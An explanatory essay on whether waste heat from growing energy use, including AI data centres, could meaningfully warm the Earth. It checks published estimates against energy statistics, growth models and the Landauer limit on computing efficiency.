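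The study didn't compare the data centre sites with similar places without data centres, so its result also includes the effects of new roads, roofs and cleared land. The heat released is also far too small to explain the reported warming of at least 1 °C out to 4.5 kilometres, an area of 64 square kilometres. If the 169-megawatt Phoenix site spread all its heat over that area, the flux would be 2.7 watts per square metre. That would warm the air by about 0.05 °C at the median sensitivity, and by less than 0.2 °C even on a winter night.

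Marinoni and colleagues also suggest that data centres might explain about 2 °C of unusual warming in Aragón, a Spanish region of 47,700 square kilometres. Even if Aragón warmed as much per watt of heat added to each square metre as the whole planet does with climate feedbacks included, 2 °C of warming would take about 120 gigawatts of heat, roughly four times Spain's average electricity use.

*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes how Jiawei Jing and others tested the claim that data centres warm the land around them. They compared 13 years of satellite images of 12 data centres near Tokyo with images of control sites. By day, the ground was about 2 °C cooler after a centre opened, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to see, warming across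 the cluster stayed below 0.3 °C. In drier climates, night-time warming began during construction, before any servers were running. Jing and others calculated that warming as large as Marinoni and colleagues reported would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the sites can release.

The Phoenix and Tokyo results are compatible. Jing also found that air near cooling vents in dry climates could warm by up to 1 °C within a few hundred metres, similar to what Sailor measured. A large data centre can warm nearby streets, but there is no good evidence that its heat warms a whole district.

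### Why a city is a poor model of a hot planet

A breeze of 3 metres per second crosses a city 20 kilometres wide in less than two hours. In that time, 12 watts per square metre can warm a kilometre-deep layer of air by only about 0.07 K. Cooler air from the countryside then replaces it.

Wind cools a city by replacing its warm air with cooler air from the countryside. If every square metre of the Earth released 12 watts, as London does, the wind would bring only equally warm air, and the heat could leave the planet only as infrared radiation. The surface would warm by about 3.6 K before feedbacks, compared with 0.2 K in London. London's ability to tolerate 12 watts per square metre is therefore not evidence that the whole planet could.

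Li and colleagues describe calculations that connect the two cases. When wind and turbulence remove heat easily, a surface loses 10 to 100 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. When the heated area is so wide that the air above it warms too, the loss falls to about 1.8 watts per square metre per degree. This corresponds to 0.56 K of warming for each watt per square metre, which is between the planetary values of 0.30 without feedbacks and 0.8 with them. The width of the heated area determines where a region lies between these limits.

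City thermometers also don't measure how the heat affects the whole planet after wind carries it away, although that effect is far too small to detect today.

### Direct heat and the Earth's energy imbalance

The Earth now absorbs more energy than it radiates, and most of the extra heat goes into the ocean. Climate scientists call the difference the Earth's energy imbalance. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*, put the imbalance at 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. They estimate that people directly release 6.0 × 10²⁰ joules a year, which is 1/36 of the imbalance. The IEA's energy total for 2025, equivalent to 0.041 watts per square metre, gives 1/33. Murphy's estimate of roughly a tenth is too high, since 0.041 watts is only 4% of the 1 watt per square metre that Murphy uses for the imbalance.

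If people stopped releasing heat tomorrow, Earth's energy imbalance would immediately shrink by about 3%. Direct heat accounts for a smaller share of the warming so far. NCAR estimated that in 2005 it equaled about 1% of the forcing from human greenhouse gases. The imbalance is smaller than the forcing because the planet has already warmed and now radiates more heat to space.

### The claim of a 6.5-year limit

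In April 2026, the same two authors predicted that heat from human activity would breach critical planetary thresholds in less than 6.5 years. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, assume that the Earth is 0.3 °C below a tipping point at 1.5 °C of warming, and that each degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules. They then divide the heat needed by the yearly imbalance:

(0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³)/(2.19 × 10²²) ≈ 6.5 years

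The denominator is all the heat the planet gains, and almost all of that is sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu call this heat gain "un-emitted waste heat", but also say that carbon emissions are its main cause. Their next equation sets the heat gain equal to human waste heat plus heat from AI, minus what AI saves by making the economy more efficient, with no term for greenhouse gases. The first part of *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* used the same three terms for human energy use alone, where they made sense.

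Burning fuel causes most greenhouse warming, but through carbon dioxide rather than the heat it releases. The 6.5-year figure is therefore a rough forecast of greenhouse warming. It implies 0.46 °C a decade, about twice the pace of recent decades. Warming may still pass 1.5 °C around that time, but that would not be evidence about the heat limit, and 1.5 °C is not a known point of ecological collapse.

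The paper also suggests that heat from AI could shorten the countdown to 4 or 5 years. That would take an average of 200 to 430 extra terawatts, starting now, which is 10 to 20 times the world's current energy use.

Dividing the same quantity by direct human heat alone gives about 240 years. Even this is too short if the release stays constant, because the calculation ignores the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates. At today's rate, direct heat would eventually warm the Earth by about 0.03 °C, and the temperature would then level off without ever reaching the 0.3 °C limit.

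## What statistics show about energy and economic growth

If direct heating becomes dangerous after five to ten doublings of energy use, when that happens depends mainly on how fast energy use grows. Most of the calculations so far assume steady growth of 1, 2 or 3% a year. Energy use has grown at about those rates for centuries, but growth has been slowing for about fifty years, and in the United States total energy use has stopped growing.

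### Growth since 1650

The longest series, which Murphy plots on Do the Math, covers energy use in the United States since 1650, including firewood. Energy use grew by an average of 2.9% a year, mostly because the population grew by 2.4% a year, from about 50,000 colonists to more than 300 million people. Energy use per person grew by only about 0.5% a year.

World figures are a better guide. Mullan and Haqq-Misra fitted exponential curves to world energy use and found growth of 2.6% a year from 1850 to 2015, but only 2.0% from 1975 to 2015. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has grown sixfold over the past 75 years, or 2.4% a year. Together these figures imply growth of about 3.4% a year in the third quarter of the 20th century, the fastest sustained growth on record.

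The slowdown has continued since. *Global energy demand up 1.3% in 2025, electricity demand up by 3%* (Burger, 2026) gives the IEA's figure for average growth in energy demand over the decade before 2025 as 1.4% a year. For 2025, the IEA reports 1.3% and the Energy Institute 1.7%.

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Five doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States since 1650 | 2.9% | 24 | 120 |
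| World, 1850 to 2015 | 2.6% | 27 | 135 |
| World, past 75 years | 2.4% | 29 | 145 |
| World, 1975 to 2015 | 2.0% | 35 | 175 |
| World, latest decade | 1.4% | 50 | 250 |
| United States, 2000 to 2025 | −0.1% | none | never |

Much of the slowdown in energy growth is due to slower population growth. The world's population grew from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to about 8.2 billion in 2025, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the growth in energy use on a logarithmic scale. Energy use per person grew by only 0.8% a year. Demographers expect the population to level off later this century or early in the next. If energy use per person then kept growing at 0.8% a year, total energy use would take about 430 years to double five times.

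### Official projections

Energy agencies expect growth in energy use to slow further. *Global Energy Outlook 2026*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, compares 15 scenarios from eight organisations, including oil companies, OPEC and the IEA. Primary energy demand falls by 2050 in four scenarios and grows by well under 1% a year in all but one of the others. At 0.5% a year, energy use would rise by 13% by 2050, less than a fifth of a doubling.

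The exception is the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments adopt no new measures. In IEA's *Expanding the world we know*, final energy consumption (the energy that reaches users, after losses in power stations and refineries) rises by about 1.3% a year over the next decade in this scenario, much as it did over the last. IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?* describes a second scenario, which also counts policies that governments have proposed but not yet passed. In that scenario, consumption grows by 1% a year to 2035. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history'*, reports that the main scenarios changed little in the IEA's November 2026 outlook, even though a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted oil and gas supplies.

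Part of this slow growth comes from replacing fuel with solar and wind power and electric cars, which can happen only once. Solar and wind power avoid the heat that fuel-burning power stations waste, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, according to the Energy Institute. As they replace fuel, primary energy use falls even if people drive as far and light as many rooms as before. This does reduce heat, but about two thirds of primary energy is wasted today, so ending all of that waste would cut energy use by a factor of three at most, which 1.6 doublings would cancel. After that, energy use would again grow as fast as demand for transport, lighting and the other things people use energy for.

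Projections can also be badly wrong. The 1970s projection of 70 terawatts by 2000 was far too high, while recent revisions have been upward. RFF finds that the IEA raised its main projection of world electricity generation in 2050 by 16.5% between 2022 and 2025, mostly because of data centres, electric vehicles and air conditioning. None of these outlooks goes past the middle of the century. Even at 2% growth, the first of the five doublings would take about ten years longer than that to complete.

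### Energy use per person in rich countries

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* shows that growth in energy use can stop. Total US energy use has stayed between 88 and 99 quadrillion British thermal units a year (2.9 to 3.3 terawatts) for about 30 years. From 2000 to 2025 it fell by an average of 0.1% a year while the population grew by about a fifth, so energy use per person fell by about a fifth, to a little over 9,000 watts.

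In most of EIA's cases, US energy use stays flat or falls slightly through 2050. Even with high economic growth or abundant oil and gas, it rises by only 0.2% a year. These results partly reflect EIA's assumption that past efficiency trends will continue. EIA is still developing the ability to model a future in which energy use and the economy grow at similar rates.

Energy demand also shows some signs of renewed growth. The IEA reports that US energy demand grew in 2025 at its second-fastest rate since 2000, excluding rebounds from recessions. Data centres accounted for half of the growth in electricity use, and a cold winter also contributed. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* puts growth in 2025 at 1.1% for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2% for the rest of the world. One year is too short to establish a new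 trend, but it makes the levelling less certain to last, even after 30 flat years.

If it holds and everyone else catches up with Americans, ten billion people using 9,300 watts each would need 93 terawatts, a little over two doublings from today. The heat released would directly warm the planet by about 0.15 K, including feedbacks. The heat limit therefore becomes a practical problem only if people use far more energy each than Americans do now, or if much of the demand comes from machines whose numbers don't depend on the size of the population.

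### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Growth that starts exponentially and levels off near a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

P = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the year when P reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any time is r(1 − P/K), so it falls steadily as energy use rises.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra drew a logistic curve through the world energy data, with a ceiling of 63.4 terawatts and a midpoint in 2050. They call it a toy model and chose the ceiling arbitrarily, but it fits the historical data adequately. With the growth parameter set to 2.6%, the long-run growth rate, the curve gives 21.7 terawatts for 2025. Exponential growth from the 2015 level gives about 22 terawatts at 2.0% a year and about 23 at 2.6%. The IEA's actual figure is 20.8 terawatts.

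The logistic curve comes closest, but the test is weak because the curve differs from the 2.0% exponential by only 0.3 terawatts, while the IEA and Energy Institute totals differ by almost 2 terawatts. Growth rates are a little more informative. Actual growth averaged 1.4% a year, compared with 1.7% for the logistic curve by 2025 and a constant 2.0% for the exponential, so the exponential fits recent decades badly. This doesn't establish where the ceiling is, because curves with very different ceilings look nearly the same before their midpoints.

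| Year | 2% growth (TW) | 1.4% growth (TW) | Logistic curve (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.7 |
| 2050 | 34 | 29 | 32 |
| 2100 | 92 | 59 | 50 |
| 2200 | 670 | 240 | 62 |
| 2300 | 4,800 | 950 | 63 |

The three curves are still within 5 terawatts of one another in 2050, but by 2300 the highest is 76 times the lowest. At the logistic ceiling, direct heating would warm the Earth by about 0.1 K, including feedbacks, and would never cause dangerous warming.

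*All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* argues more generally that long-run growth looks exponential because it consists of many S-curves stacked on top of one another. Each ends when some resource runs out, and another begins. This describes the energy system fairly well, since coal overtook wood and oil overtook coal while total energy use kept rising. It is also a reason not to assume that the present slowdown will last, because a curve fitted to data from the age of fossil fuels can't account for energy sources or uses that don't exist yet.

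### Von Hoerner's forecast for 2050

In 1975 Sebastian von Hoerner made a forecast that is specific and old enough to check. According to Mullan and Haqq-Misra, he calculated that reaching his limit of 1 K of direct heating would take 2,100 terawatts. Assuming 7% annual growth in energy use, he concluded that this would happen in about 2050.

On that path, energy use would have been nearly 390 terawatts in 2025, more than 18 times the actual figure. To reach von Hoerner's limit by 2050, energy use would now have to grow a hundredfold in 25 years, or by 20% a year, so the forecast has failed unless there is an economic transformation.

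Von Hoerner's physics was sound. The energy-balance formula without feedbacks gives 1 K of warming at 1,700 terawatts, and at 7% growth, energy use would rise from that to 2,100 terawatts in only about three years. His mistake was to take the 7% growth rate from figures for Western economies during an exceptional boom and apply it to the whole world for 75 years. Energy use increased about 2.5-fold between 1975 and 2025, whereas growth of 7% a year would have increased it 29-fold.

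He made a similar mistake about population. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues had noticed that the population's growth rate had historically risen with the population itself:

dN/dt = γ₀N²

In the equation von Hoerner used, the population N grows at a rate proportional to N², rather than to N as in ordinary exponential growth. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite after a time 1/(γ₀N₀), where N₀ is the starting population. Von Hoerner put in 3.7 billion people and a γ₀ of 5 × 10⁻¹² per year, which gives 54 years from 1972, or 2026. There are now a little over 8 billion people. The equation described history well until people in richer and better educated societies began to have fewer children.

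Von Hoerner also overlooked greenhouse warming, which has already passed the 1 K that he expected from direct heat.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra redid the calculation with slower growth. At 2.6% a year, direct heating becomes an important part of climate change in about 2260 and reaches their 12 K limit in 2290. At 2.0%, the dates are 2330 and 2370. They use the 2.6% dates in their summary, although they describe 2.0% as the current rate. They also move von Hoerner's date for a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, from 2400 to 3140.

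These dates have also begun to move later. At the latest decade's growth rate of 1.4%, energy use would reach the 12 K limit in about 2525, some 150 years later than at 2.0%. Even von Hoerner's limit of 2,100 terawatts would be more than 300 years away. In the half-century since his paper, estimates of how much heat the Earth can take have hardly changed, but the expected date of reaching the limit has moved later by much more than 50 years.

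### Murphy's argument about the economy

Economic output has grown faster than energy use, and many economists expect it to keep growing even after energy use levels off. Murphy thinks economic growth cannot continue indefinitely. Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* recounts his argument about this with an economics professor at a dinner.

Energy use has to stop growing because of the heat limit, and Murphy expects this within a century or two. After that, the economy can grow only if people get more value out of each joule. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) divides the gap between economic growth and energy growth into efficiency and everything else.

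Efficiency can't improve forever, because no machine can deliver more energy than it receives. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy estimates that efficiency can only about double from here, which would take 70 years at 1% a year.

"Everything else" means a shift towards activities that need little energy for each dollar they earn, such as law, finance and software. Murphy accepts that this shift has happened and can go further. But the activities that need energy would have to keep shrinking as a share of the economy. Overcoming Bias' *Murphy on Growth Limits* quotes the central passage, in which energy starts at roughly 10% of world output. If the supply and price of energy stay fixed while the economy grows by 2% a year, that share falls to 1.4% after a century and to 0.01% after 350 years.

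Murphy finds it absurd that the world's whole energy supply could cost only a ten-thousandth of world income. A few rich people could then buy all of it, and food would stop arriving. Everyone else would bid the price up long before that happened. Murphy concludes that energy's share of the economy has a floor, and that once the share reaches it, the rest of the economy has to stop growing too.

Murphy thinks moving life into computers wouldn't avoid this, because some people would refuse to live in a simulation. In UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, he adds that virtual activities such as bitcoin mining use a great deal of energy and that people will always need food.

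### The economists' reply

The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, calls the argument about the price floor bad economics and offers air as a counterexample. Nobody can live without air, yet it costs nothing, so a good can be vital without taking up any particular share of income. Air is not a close match for Murphy's case, however, because it is free only while there is more than enough for everyone, and energy under a strict heat limit would be scarce.

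Farming is a better comparison. Most of the world's workers once farmed, but farming now makes up one or two percent of output in rich countries, where people eat more than before. Land suitable for crops is limited, yet nobody has bought up the food supply.

Murphy's argument has a more serious gap, which remains even if the floor exists. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of value, 10 of them energy. Over a few decades, people find ways to make twice as much of everything else with the same energy, and the price of energy doubles along with incomes. Energy's share is still 10%, even though people have twice as much of everything else. A floor under the share therefore limits how cheap energy can become relative to income, but not how much people can produce with it. To get a limit on output, Murphy needs a separate premise, that beyond some point nobody can create more value without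 using more energy.

That premise may be true, but it doesn't follow from physics. The value of something is what people are willing to give up for it, which has no fixed relation to energy use. For example, a better drug can take the same energy to make as a worse one. Smith also responds to the point about people who refuse a virtual life, arguing that an economy can grow without benefiting everyone in it.

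Economists and physicists have long disagreed about how much economic output depends on energy. In a competitive market, an input's share of costs measures how much a small change in it affects output, so if energy is 10% of the economy, losing 1% of it reduces output by about 0.1%. Econbrowser's *Energy theory of value* (2005) notes how much this claim aggravates physical scientists, and quotes Stuart Staniford's objection that almost everything of economic importance involves applying force to some object. The two views can both be right, because the cost share is a good guide to the effect of losing 1% of the energy supply but not of losing all of it.

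Still, the economists' position also requires an extraordinary rise in the value people get from each joule. If output grew by 2% a year on a flat energy supply, that value would be a thousand times as high after 350 years. Nothing rules this out, but no experience supports it. The dispute matters less for the heat limit than it seems to, because both sides can accept that energy use on the Earth must stop growing. If the economists are right, ending that growth will do much less economic harm.

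### Decoupling

Statistics can show how much economic output has decoupled from energy use so far. Decoupling is relative if energy use grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if energy use falls while the economy grows.

| | Energy use | Economic output | Output per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, past 75 years | 6 times (2.4% a year) | 14 times (3.6% a year) | 2.3 times (1.1% a year) |
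| United States, 2000 to 2025 | 0.98 times (−0.1% a year) | 1.7 times (2.2% a year) | 1.8 times (2.3% a year) |

The world has had only relative decoupling, meaning that energy use has grown, but more slowly than the economy. Over 75 years, growth in output per joule offset about a third of the effect of economic growth on energy use. For energy use to stay flat while the economy grows by 2% a year, output per joule would have to rise almost twice as fast as it has.

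The United States managed that for 25 years. This counts against a strict reading of Murphy's argument, because Americans now get 1.8 times as much output from each joule as in 2000, and the gains haven't obviously slowed. If efficiency alone had produced these gains, they would have used up most of the factor of two that Murphy says remains. But much of the improvement came from the "everything else" that he thinks must run out later.

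Some of the American improvement is not real decoupling, because when a factory moves abroad, its energy use leaves the national statistics even though Americans may still buy what it makes. Replacing coal plants with wind and solar power also lowers primary energy use, but this can happen only once. The world can't move its factories elsewhere, so its slower 1.1% improvement is the safer figure for long-run calculations.

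Neither record is long enough to settle the argument. A factor of 2.3 over 75 years is consistent with either an eventual ceiling of 5 or no ceiling.

### Rebound

Efficiency also lowers the cost of using energy, which encourages people to use more. If a better boiler should save a household 100 units of fuel, but the family responds by keeping the house warmer and saves only 70, the rebound is 30%:

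rebound = 1 − (actual saving)/(expected saving)

Total energy use rises when increased use offsets more than 100% of the energy that an efficiency improvement would otherwise save. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this had happened with coal, because better steam engines made it worth using steam for many more purposes.

The size of the rebound strongly affects how long efficiency gains can delay the heat limit. With a 50% rebound, a tenfold gain in efficiency saves 45% of the energy rather than 90%, and at 2% annual growth it delays the limit by 30 years instead of 115.

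Technosphere's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* claims that better efficiency will increase total energy use, but offers no measurements. American figures are hard to reconcile with this as a general rule. Over 25 years, output per joule rose by 2.3% a year and the population grew by a fifth, yet total energy use fell slightly. If the rebound had been above 100% throughout the economy, energy use should have risen, unless industry moving abroad hid the increase.

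National totals can't show whether the rebound was 20% or 80%. Measuring it would require knowing how much energy Americans would have used without the improvements, and how fast the economy would have grown, since cheaper energy services also contribute to growth. New uses of energy make the rebound even harder to measure. Evans reports that cooling will account for 40% of the growth in the world's useful energy over the next decade. Some of that demand exists because air conditioners have become cheap to run, but much of it comes from rising incomes and a hotter climate.

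### Explosive growth from AI and robots

Growth in energy use has slowed largely because there are fewer births than demographers once expected, and because people who already have a heated house and a car don't need many more. Some economists and AI researchers argue that growth could escape these limits if machines did the work instead of people.

A 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the foundation Open Philanthropy and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments about explosive growth. They define it as growth in world output of 30% a year, about ten times the historical rate, which would double the economy every two to three years. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes and criticises both works. The research organisation Forethought has written about a similar "industrial explosion", in which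 AI and robots build more factories and more robots.

The models start from a standard equation for output:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Adding machines without workers gives diminishing returns. If α is 0.3, twice as much capital raises output by only 23%. But if AI can do every job, people can produce labour in the same way as machines, by building more of it. L drops out, K includes the AI workers, and α now measures the returns to everything that an economy can accumulate. If a share s of output goes into new capital, then

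dK/dt = sAK^α

Growth slows over time if α is below 1 and continues at a constant rate if α equals 1. If α is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and becomes infinite at a definite date. Von Foerster's population equation has the same form, with an exponent of 2.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the effective exponent would probably exceed 1, because AI researchers would also improve technology. They use an estimate of 0.32 for the return on research, so α needs to be only 0.68 for the two to sum to 1. The estimate already accounts for evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. In the United States, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

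FAI objects that the result is fragile, because a slightly lower exponent would turn explosive growth into ordinary growth. It expects the return on research to fall if the number of AI researchers multiplies, although it doesn't estimate how quickly. It also argues that increasing returns in one industry don't add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more productive as it grows, but customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and knowing how to make pizza doesn't help much with making hamburgers. Output also needs buyers, and FAI expects that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, the result would be a glut like China's empty cities. It still thinks AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but not to a sustained 30%.

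The objection about customers matters less for the heat limit than for welfare, because a factory that builds more factories warms the planet whether or not anyone wants its products. Von Foerster's failed forecast is not a strong objection either. It failed because people chose to have fewer children, but AI workers would multiply as fast as their owners found profitable.

The equation as FAI presents it has no term for energy. Adding one shows how soon the heat limit would start to matter. The table shows how long that would take, starting from today's energy use, if the economy grew by 30% a year under different assumptions about decoupling.

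| Assumption | Growth in energy use | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use grows as fast as output | 30% a year | 13 years | 26 years |
| Output per joule rises at the recent US rate | 27% a year | 14 years | 29 years |
| Energy and output keep the proportion of the past 75 years | 20% a year | 19 years | 39 years |

The ocean would hold back more of the warming than it does under slow growth. But even if it held back two thirds, the third row would gain only about six years and the others four. To keep energy use flat, people would have to cut the energy used per dollar of output by 23% a year, ten times the American rate.

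Technosphere concludes that tightening thermodynamic limits will prevent AI from causing explosive growth at all. The numbers support the weaker claim that heat would prevent such growth from lasting fifty years on the Earth's surface. Today's energy use is at least five doublings below the level at which direct heating causes 1 K of warming, so heat would not stop explosive growth from starting or from lasting a decade or two. Other shortages could come first, because solar farms on all the world's land, at today's output, would support only 5.3 doublings.

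The energy statistics for 2025 show no sign of explosive growth, apart from the data centres that now drive much of the increase in American electricity use. But if such growth began, dates projected from past trends would no longer hold. If energy use began to grow by 30% a year in the early 2030s, it would reach von Hoerner's 2,100 terawatts by about 2050, the year he predicted.

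## Computing and the heat it releases

Data centres could make energy use grow quickly even if the population does not, but they are still a small source of heat. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, an average of 55 gigawatts. That is 0.27% of the world's energy use and 1.7% of its electricity use, which IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Averaged over the planet, the heat from this electricity would eventually warm the surface by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

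The power stations that supply data centres also release heat. According to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026), natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewable sources will supply around 70% of data centres' electricity. If all data centres ran on stations that release three joules of heat for each joule of electricity, they would account for 0.8% of world energy use.

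Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and use by those built for AI grew by 50%. The IEA report projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's November 2026 outlook projects roughly 1,000 if governments carry out their stated policies. These projections imply growth of 14 to 16% a year. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives a lower estimate for 2025, 447 terawatt-hours, but projects a rise of nearly 26% in 2026. Growth of 15% a year would close the gap between the two estimates for 2025 in about seven months.

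AI may also change energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. But well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by then, nearly four times the electricity that all data centres would use in 2030.

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu propose an "exchange rate" between the heat that computing releases and the heat it prevents elsewhere, which they illustrate with ten joules saved for each joule used. In their example, planning routes for the world's 40,000 large ships might take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. The exchange rate could be excellent for some time, but the savings can never exceed the energy that people would otherwise have used, so they can't offset the heat from computing that keeps growing.

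### Growth at 15% a year

A quantity that grows 15% a year doubles about every five years. The table shows how long data centres would take to reach several levels of energy use, starting from 55 gigawatts in 2025.

| Level | Power (TW) | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Today's total energy use | 20.8 | 42 |
| 1 K of direct heating, with feedbacks | 620 | 67 |
| 1 K of direct heating, without feedbacks | 1,700 | 74 |
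| 3 K of direct heating, with feedbacks | 1,880 | 75 |
| Boiling | 220,000 | 109 |

Counting the heat from power stations would bring each date forward by up to eight years.

These dates are not forecasts, because nobody has a good reason to expect 15% growth to last that long. Money would limit growth long before heat did. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA, which expects investment to rise another 75% in 2026. If investment grew from its 2025 level at the same rate as electricity use, it would reach $150 trillion a year after 42 years. World output in 2025 was about $209 trillion, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate quoted in the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026). If output kept growing at 3.6% a year, its average for the past 75 years, data centre investment would equal about a sixth of world output after 42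 years and twice world output after 67. Growth could continue that long only if data centres became much cheaper per watt or the economy grew explosively.

Shortages are already slowing construction. The IEA expects a lack of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, and developers are also waiting for gas turbines and grid connections. The agency thinks these shortages make very fast growth less likely before 2030, but that higher demand is possible afterwards.

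Data centres currently account for little of the growth in total energy use. Their electricity use rose by about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 3% of the increase in world energy supply.

### The 67-year estimate

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, gives a much shorter time to boiling. The paper's rule is the earlier formula for exponential growth in different symbols:

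t = k/r, where k = ln(L/D₀)

Here r is the growth rate, D₀ the starting demand and L the limit, so k depends only on how far the limit is from the starting demand. Nachtrieb and Smith examine five limits, from the exhaustion of fuels to the speed at which people could settle other star systems. For boiling, they find k = 10.0. If demand grew at r = 0.15, the recent growth rate of data-centre electricity use, it would reach that limit in 67 years.

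The result depends on which demand they start from. *The Kelvin Limit* takes it to be the demand from data centres alone, but the numbers point to the whole world's energy use. For a society that runs only on renewable energy, k is about 9% lower, or 9.1. If this limit means all the sunlight reaching the Earth, which the paper puts at 5.47 million exajoules a year, the starting demand is

5,470,000/e^9.1 ≈ 610 exajoules a year

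That is close to the world's total energy use and about 350 times what data centres use. The same starting point gives k = 10.0 for boiling if the Earth begins at 255 kelvins, its temperature without a greenhouse effect. Leaving out the greenhouse effect roughly doubles the boiling limit, from the table's 220,000 terawatts to about 430,000. This makes little difference, because one doubling takes less than five years at that rate.

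A much larger error comes from combining the world's energy use with the growth rate of data centres. The 67-year figure would be right if all energy use, including heating, transport and steelmaking, started growing by 15% a year now. If the calculation starts from the energy use of data centres alone, k is 15.2 and the time to boiling is about 100 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. Their starting figure for AI, 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, matches the share of all data centres, including those that store photographs and run websites. At r = 0.15, the 2050 date holds only if other electricity use stays flat. If other use grows by 3% a year, AI would match it in about 2059. Because the slower-growing uses make up most of the total until then, world electricity use would now be growing by about 3.2% a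 year, rising to 9% when data centres used half of it. The abstract suggests that AI could raise the growth rate from 3% to 15%, but on these figures that would happen in the second half of this century at the earliest.

The rule is sound, and the main conclusion still holds after the correction. Growth of 15% a year would reach any limit on the Earth within little more than a century, even from a very small start.

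### The least heat that erasing a bit releases

Greater efficiency could let people do more computing without releasing more heat, but for ordinary computers this efficiency has a limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer can release when it erases one bit of information.

A box containing a single gas molecule can represent a bit. If the molecule is in the left half, the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half, the bit is 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule in the left half, whichever side it started on. One way is to take out the partition between the halves and slowly push the molecule to the left with a piston. A molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts an average pressure of k_BT/V, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving the volume from V₀ therefore takes work

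W = ∫ (k_BT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀, which is k_BT ln 2

The molecule stays at the same temperature, so it has no more energy than before, and all of the work leaves as heat.

Erasing a bit releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, whatever method is used. Doing so reduces two possible states to one, which lowers the bit's entropy by k_B ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least that much, so they must absorb heat. At 300 kelvins, this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

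Cooling a computer lowers the limit but doesn't reduce the minimum total heat released on Earth. At 4.2 kelvins, the temperature of liquid helium, the minimum heat from erasing a bit is 1/71 of what it is at 300 kelvins. But a perfect refrigerator would release 71 joules into a room at 300 kelvins for every joule it removed from the computer, and a real one would release more. The total is therefore at least as high as the room-temperature limit.

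### How far chips are from the limit

Nvidia's specifications for its main AI chips show how quickly hardware has improved. The table gives the peak rate for arithmetic with 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year | Power (W) | Operations per second | Joules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
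| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ |

Efficiency rose 5.4-fold in seven years, or 27% a year, doubling every 2.9 years. If that pace has continued, a chip released in 2026 uses about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is less than twice as efficient as the B200, so the B200 is close enough for the calculations that follow. Actual programs use more energy per operation than these figures, because they rarely keep a chip fully busy and because memory, networks and cooling also need power.

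A B200 operation takes 150 million times as much energy as the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, but each operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes very roughly a thousand logic gates, each of which discards about one bit. The least heat per operation is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the B200 uses 150,000 times that much. Efficiency could double 17 times before reaching that limit, which would take about 50 years at the recent pace. If the estimate of a thousand bits is wrong by a factor of ten, the number of doublings changes by a little over three.

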